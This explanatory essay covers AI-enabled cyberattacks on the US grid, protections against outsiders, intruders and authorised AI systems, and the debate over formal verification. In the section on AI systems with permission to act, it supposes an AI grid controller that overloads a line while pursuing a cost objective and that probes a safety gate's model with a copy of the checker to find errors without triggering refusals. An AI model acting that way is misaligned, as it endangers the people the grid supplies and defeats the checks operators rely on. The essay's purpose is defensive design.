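The largest scenario comes from Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The paper estimates that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 17 billion person-hours without power. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million customer-hours. The first figure is about 12,000 times the second, which fits GovAI's description of the scenario as four orders of magnitude worse than any grid cyberattack so far.

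Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a cascade and then keep the power from coming back. In both cases, he finds that the main obstacle is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step.

A calculation shows why the number of targets matters. Suppose an attacker needs to disable 50 sites and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. With 50 attempts, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of disabling them all, but with 60, the chance of disabling at least 50 rises to about 97%. AI systems that could run many attacks in parallel might therefore remove much of the difficulty of disabling many sites. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, makes a similar point about AI turning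 manageable intrusions into large crises.

GovAI still advises against using the $100 billion scenario to trigger costly protections specific to it. AI that let low-skilled attackers do this much damage would probably be more dangerous in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside a war. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack easier to carry out and a more useful threshold. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* attributes about that much damage to NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm.

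GovAI's summary doesn't give a probability for the $100 billion attack. The figures that others have published are thresholds for planning:

- *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an earlier analysis of a $100 billion attack, says AI companies and governments should give the risk more attention if it reaches 1–5% a year.
- A 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge has 93 million people losing power at a cost of $243 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. Its developers placed it within the once-in-200-years range that insurers should prepare for, according to *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*.

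Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, calls a cyberattack that blacks out tens of millions of people highly improbable, because past attacks caused smaller and more easily repaired outages than people had feared. That record is good evidence about past attackers but weaker evidence about attackers with much better AI. The case for acting soon is strongest for attacks that would cause well under $100 billion in damage, because they need fewer targets and less coordination.

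### Protections and the senders they stop

A protection can make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the harm if it does. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) estimate how AI changes both, along with the number of attackers and how often they attack. If AI doubled both the number of attackers and how often each one attacked, expected harm would be four times as high. A utility would need protections that removed three-quarters of that harm to bring it back to its original level.

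The table compares protections against three kinds of sender. The outsider has no password or key. The intruder has taken over a workstation where a dispatcher is already logged in, as in Ukraine in 2015. The AI system has the utility's permission to send commands but sends a harmful one.

| Protection | Outsider | Intruder at a dispatcher's workstation | Authorised AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Usually stops them | No, the dispatcher has already logged in | No |
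| Signed commands | Stops them if the keys are safe | No, the workstation signs the command | No |
| Hardwired interlock | Blocks the few actions it covers | Blocks the same actions | Blocks the same actions |
| One-way link out of the substation | Stops commands over that link | Stops them too | The AI can advise but can't act |
| Rate limit | Slows the attack | Slows the attack | Slows the damage |
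| Operation by hand only | Stops remote commands, but a caller might deceive the crew | Stops remote commands, but false displays might mislead staff | Staff can refuse, if they notice the mistake |
| Proof gate | Blocks effects that the specification forbids | Blocks the same effects | Blocks the same effects, if the model is right |

Multi-factor login and signatures are the best first purchases against outsiders because they cost far less than a model of the grid and also stop harmful commands that a gate's specification doesn't cover. They are almost useless against the other two senders.

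Hardwired interlocks, one-way links and rate limits work against all three because they don't depend on who sent the command. A limit of one remote breaker opening every ten minutes would hold any sender to about six an hour without requiring a power flow calculation. But the limit would also slow dispatchers who had to disconnect customers quickly to prevent a cascade.

An interlock offers this protection only if it is physically wired rather than programmed. Trend Micro, a security company, explains that PLCs replaced banks of hardwired relays with reprogrammable logic. The controllers named in the August advisory include safety models, so an intruder might be able to rewrite an interlock stored in one.

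Requiring a person to operate the equipment is a weaker check than it seems, because that person may be relying on a false display, just as a prover may be relying on false measurements. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF, 2026), an earlier US advisory, concerned attacks already under way in April. According to Forkast, the attackers altered operators' displays, disabled alarms and changed passwords to lock staff out.

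### AI systems with permission to act

Checking effects can add most against the intruder at the workstation and the authorised AI system, because in both cases nothing is wrong with the message itself. The AI case will probably become more common. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes AI improving the demand forecasts operators use to schedule reserves. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes a hypothetical AI system that responds to grid problems within milliseconds. It warns that such a system might hallucinate, miss a critical condition or pursue the wrong objective, and argues that "probably safe" isn't good enough for a power grid.

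An AI that starts as an advisor may not remain one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a tool becomes an agent once someone adds a simple loop that queries it for the best action and carries out the answer. A utility could add such a loop to a program that recommends plans for opening and closing switches, perhaps because dispatchers had approved every recommendation for a year.

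Suppose a utility tells such a program to finish maintenance as cheaply as possible. The program opens a line on a hot afternoon, when a crew is available at the normal rate, and a neighbouring line overloads. Of the protections in the table, only a gate that calculated line flows would be likely to refuse that command automatically. If the AI system did the analysis itself, a certificate would also let the utility check the answer without having to trust the system.

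The AI system might still find the gate's mistakes. Suppose the gate's model is wrong about one in a million of the commands it approves. Dispatchers who sent 1,000 commands a day would run into such an error about once every three years. An AI system that examined a million possible commands before sending one could expect to find an error on the first day. To recognise it, the system would need to know where the model differs from the real grid, which it might learn by comparing the model's predictions with the control room's records. If it also had a copy of the checker, it could search for errors without triggering any refusals. A utility could make this harder by limiting the AI system to a short list of commands and requiring larger safety margins for them.

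As in the Iberian blackout, a gate also wouldn't help if the AI system never sent a command that the grid needed.

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that a proof can only cover a mathematical description. Descriptions of the physical world are rough, so he expects estimates of safety rather than guarantees. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

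Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting conditions. He expects AI to be better at finding proofs than at building the models those proofs depend on. And he points out that a proof about a machine is useful only if someone inspects the real machine to confirm that it matches the description.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to dividing a guarantee into a world model, a specification and a verifier: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the things that could go wrong and ask directly why each would or wouldn't happen. He still wants formal verification as one method among several.

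His other main objection is that neural networks contain billions of numbers, far too many for today's tools to analyze. This matters less for a gate, because it can check the command without analyzing the network that chose it.

Omohundro replies that people can design systems to be verifiable. He wants infrastructure that a defined class of attackers provably can't push past stated limits, such as hardware that never leaks its secret keys, rather than a proof that an AI system will always behave well. He says people can already build such infrastructure, but it takes so much work that they usually try only when the stakes are high. He expects AI to make it fast and cheap.

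The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Dickson's strongest examples are very broad, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, which would require a model of the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose proving narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. On the grid, "this command will not contribute to a blackout" is a broad claim, and "this breaker never closes more than 10 degrees out of step" is a narrow one. Dickson himself supports verifying the code that runs power plants.

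### How well the grid suits either argument

The grid supports Omohundro's case much better than DNA does, because engineers know the equations for line flows. But the inputs to those equations can be wrong. Measurements can be false, and in the Iberian blackout some plants didn't follow their official settings. People also change the grid while a proof is still in force, for example when a crew switches a line by hand or customers turn on their air conditioners earlier than expected.

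Researchers disagree on how to model some standard equipment. Carnegie Mellon University notes that many studies of grid attacks use synthetic or outdated networks, and that different ways of modelling reserves and load shedding often produce conflicting results. Most studies also assume normal operation, although weaknesses often emerge when the grid is already under stress. A gate built on one of these models would be least reliable under that stress, when a wrong command could do the most harm.

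A safety margin can cover some of this error. If the model's predicted flows may be wrong by up to 10%, a gate protecting an 80 MW line can require a predicted flow of at most 80 / 1.1 ≈ 73 MW. In the three-bus example, the gate would then block a command to open the direct line when demand was 75 MW, although opening it would probably do no harm.

Operators can check whether the margin is large enough by routinely comparing predicted and measured flows. If they checked 3,000 commands and never found an error above 10%, they could be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about one command in 1,000. This holds only if future commands resemble the ones they checked. An intruder would look for commands unlike these, and few of the 3,000 would have been issued during an emergency.

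Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the grid as a whole. A proof about line flows depends on an estimate of how accurate the model is, so utilities shouldn't advertise it as a guarantee against blackouts. Requiring a proof could still block many harmful commands, including some that every simpler check would let through.

Omohundro is right about the parts that engineers can redesign. The flow on an ordinary line depends on the whole network, but the flow on a direct-current link depends mainly on how operators set the converters at each end. If the converters have a built-in limit of 500 MW, no command can make the link carry more. Engineers can prove that from the converters' design, without knowing the live state of the grid. But they can't control the weather or what customers do, and replacing the existing relays would take decades.

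### When is a fixed limit enough?

A fixed limit gives most of the benefit of a proof when the device can measure the danger itself, the right limit seldom changes, and wrongly refusing a command does little harm. The synchronism check and the rule against earthing a live line both meet all three conditions.

Limits on line flows can sometimes work too. In the three-bus grid, the direct line carries two-thirds of the demand at bus 3. If a dispatcher opens it, the other route has to carry all the demand, which is one and a half times what the direct line was carrying. The other route can carry 80 MW, so a fixed rule at the breaker could be:

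open line 1–3 only if it carries less than 80 / 1.5 ≈ 53 MW.

At 75 MW of demand, the line carries 50 MW and the rule allows the command, but at 90 MW, the line carries 60 MW and the rule blocks it. A gate that checked line limits would give the same results, but this rule needs only one local measurement.

The rule fails if line 1–2 is already out of service. With 50 MW of demand, the direct line then carries all of it. That is below the rule's 53 MW limit, so the rule allows the command and bus 3 loses its supply. Engineers can fix this by also requiring lines 1–2 and 2–3 to be in service. The breaker then needs reliable information from elsewhere, but it still doesn't need a proof.

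This approach becomes too restrictive as the network grows. Suppose each line is in service 98% of the time, independently of the others. Ten lines would all be in service 82% of the time, but 50 lines would all be in service only 36% of the time, so a rule that depends on 50 other lines would block planned work on most days. Engineers could write a separate rule for each combination of lines, but 50 lines have about a million billion combinations. A fresh calculation only has to cover the combination that exists at that moment.

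Even then, the utility may not need a proof. If its own engineers wrote and tested the program that calculates the flows, a second program from a different supplier could check the answer. A certificate is worth the extra work when the analysis comes from an AI system or supplier that the utility has no good reason to trust, or when the calculation is too slow to repeat before the command must be sent.
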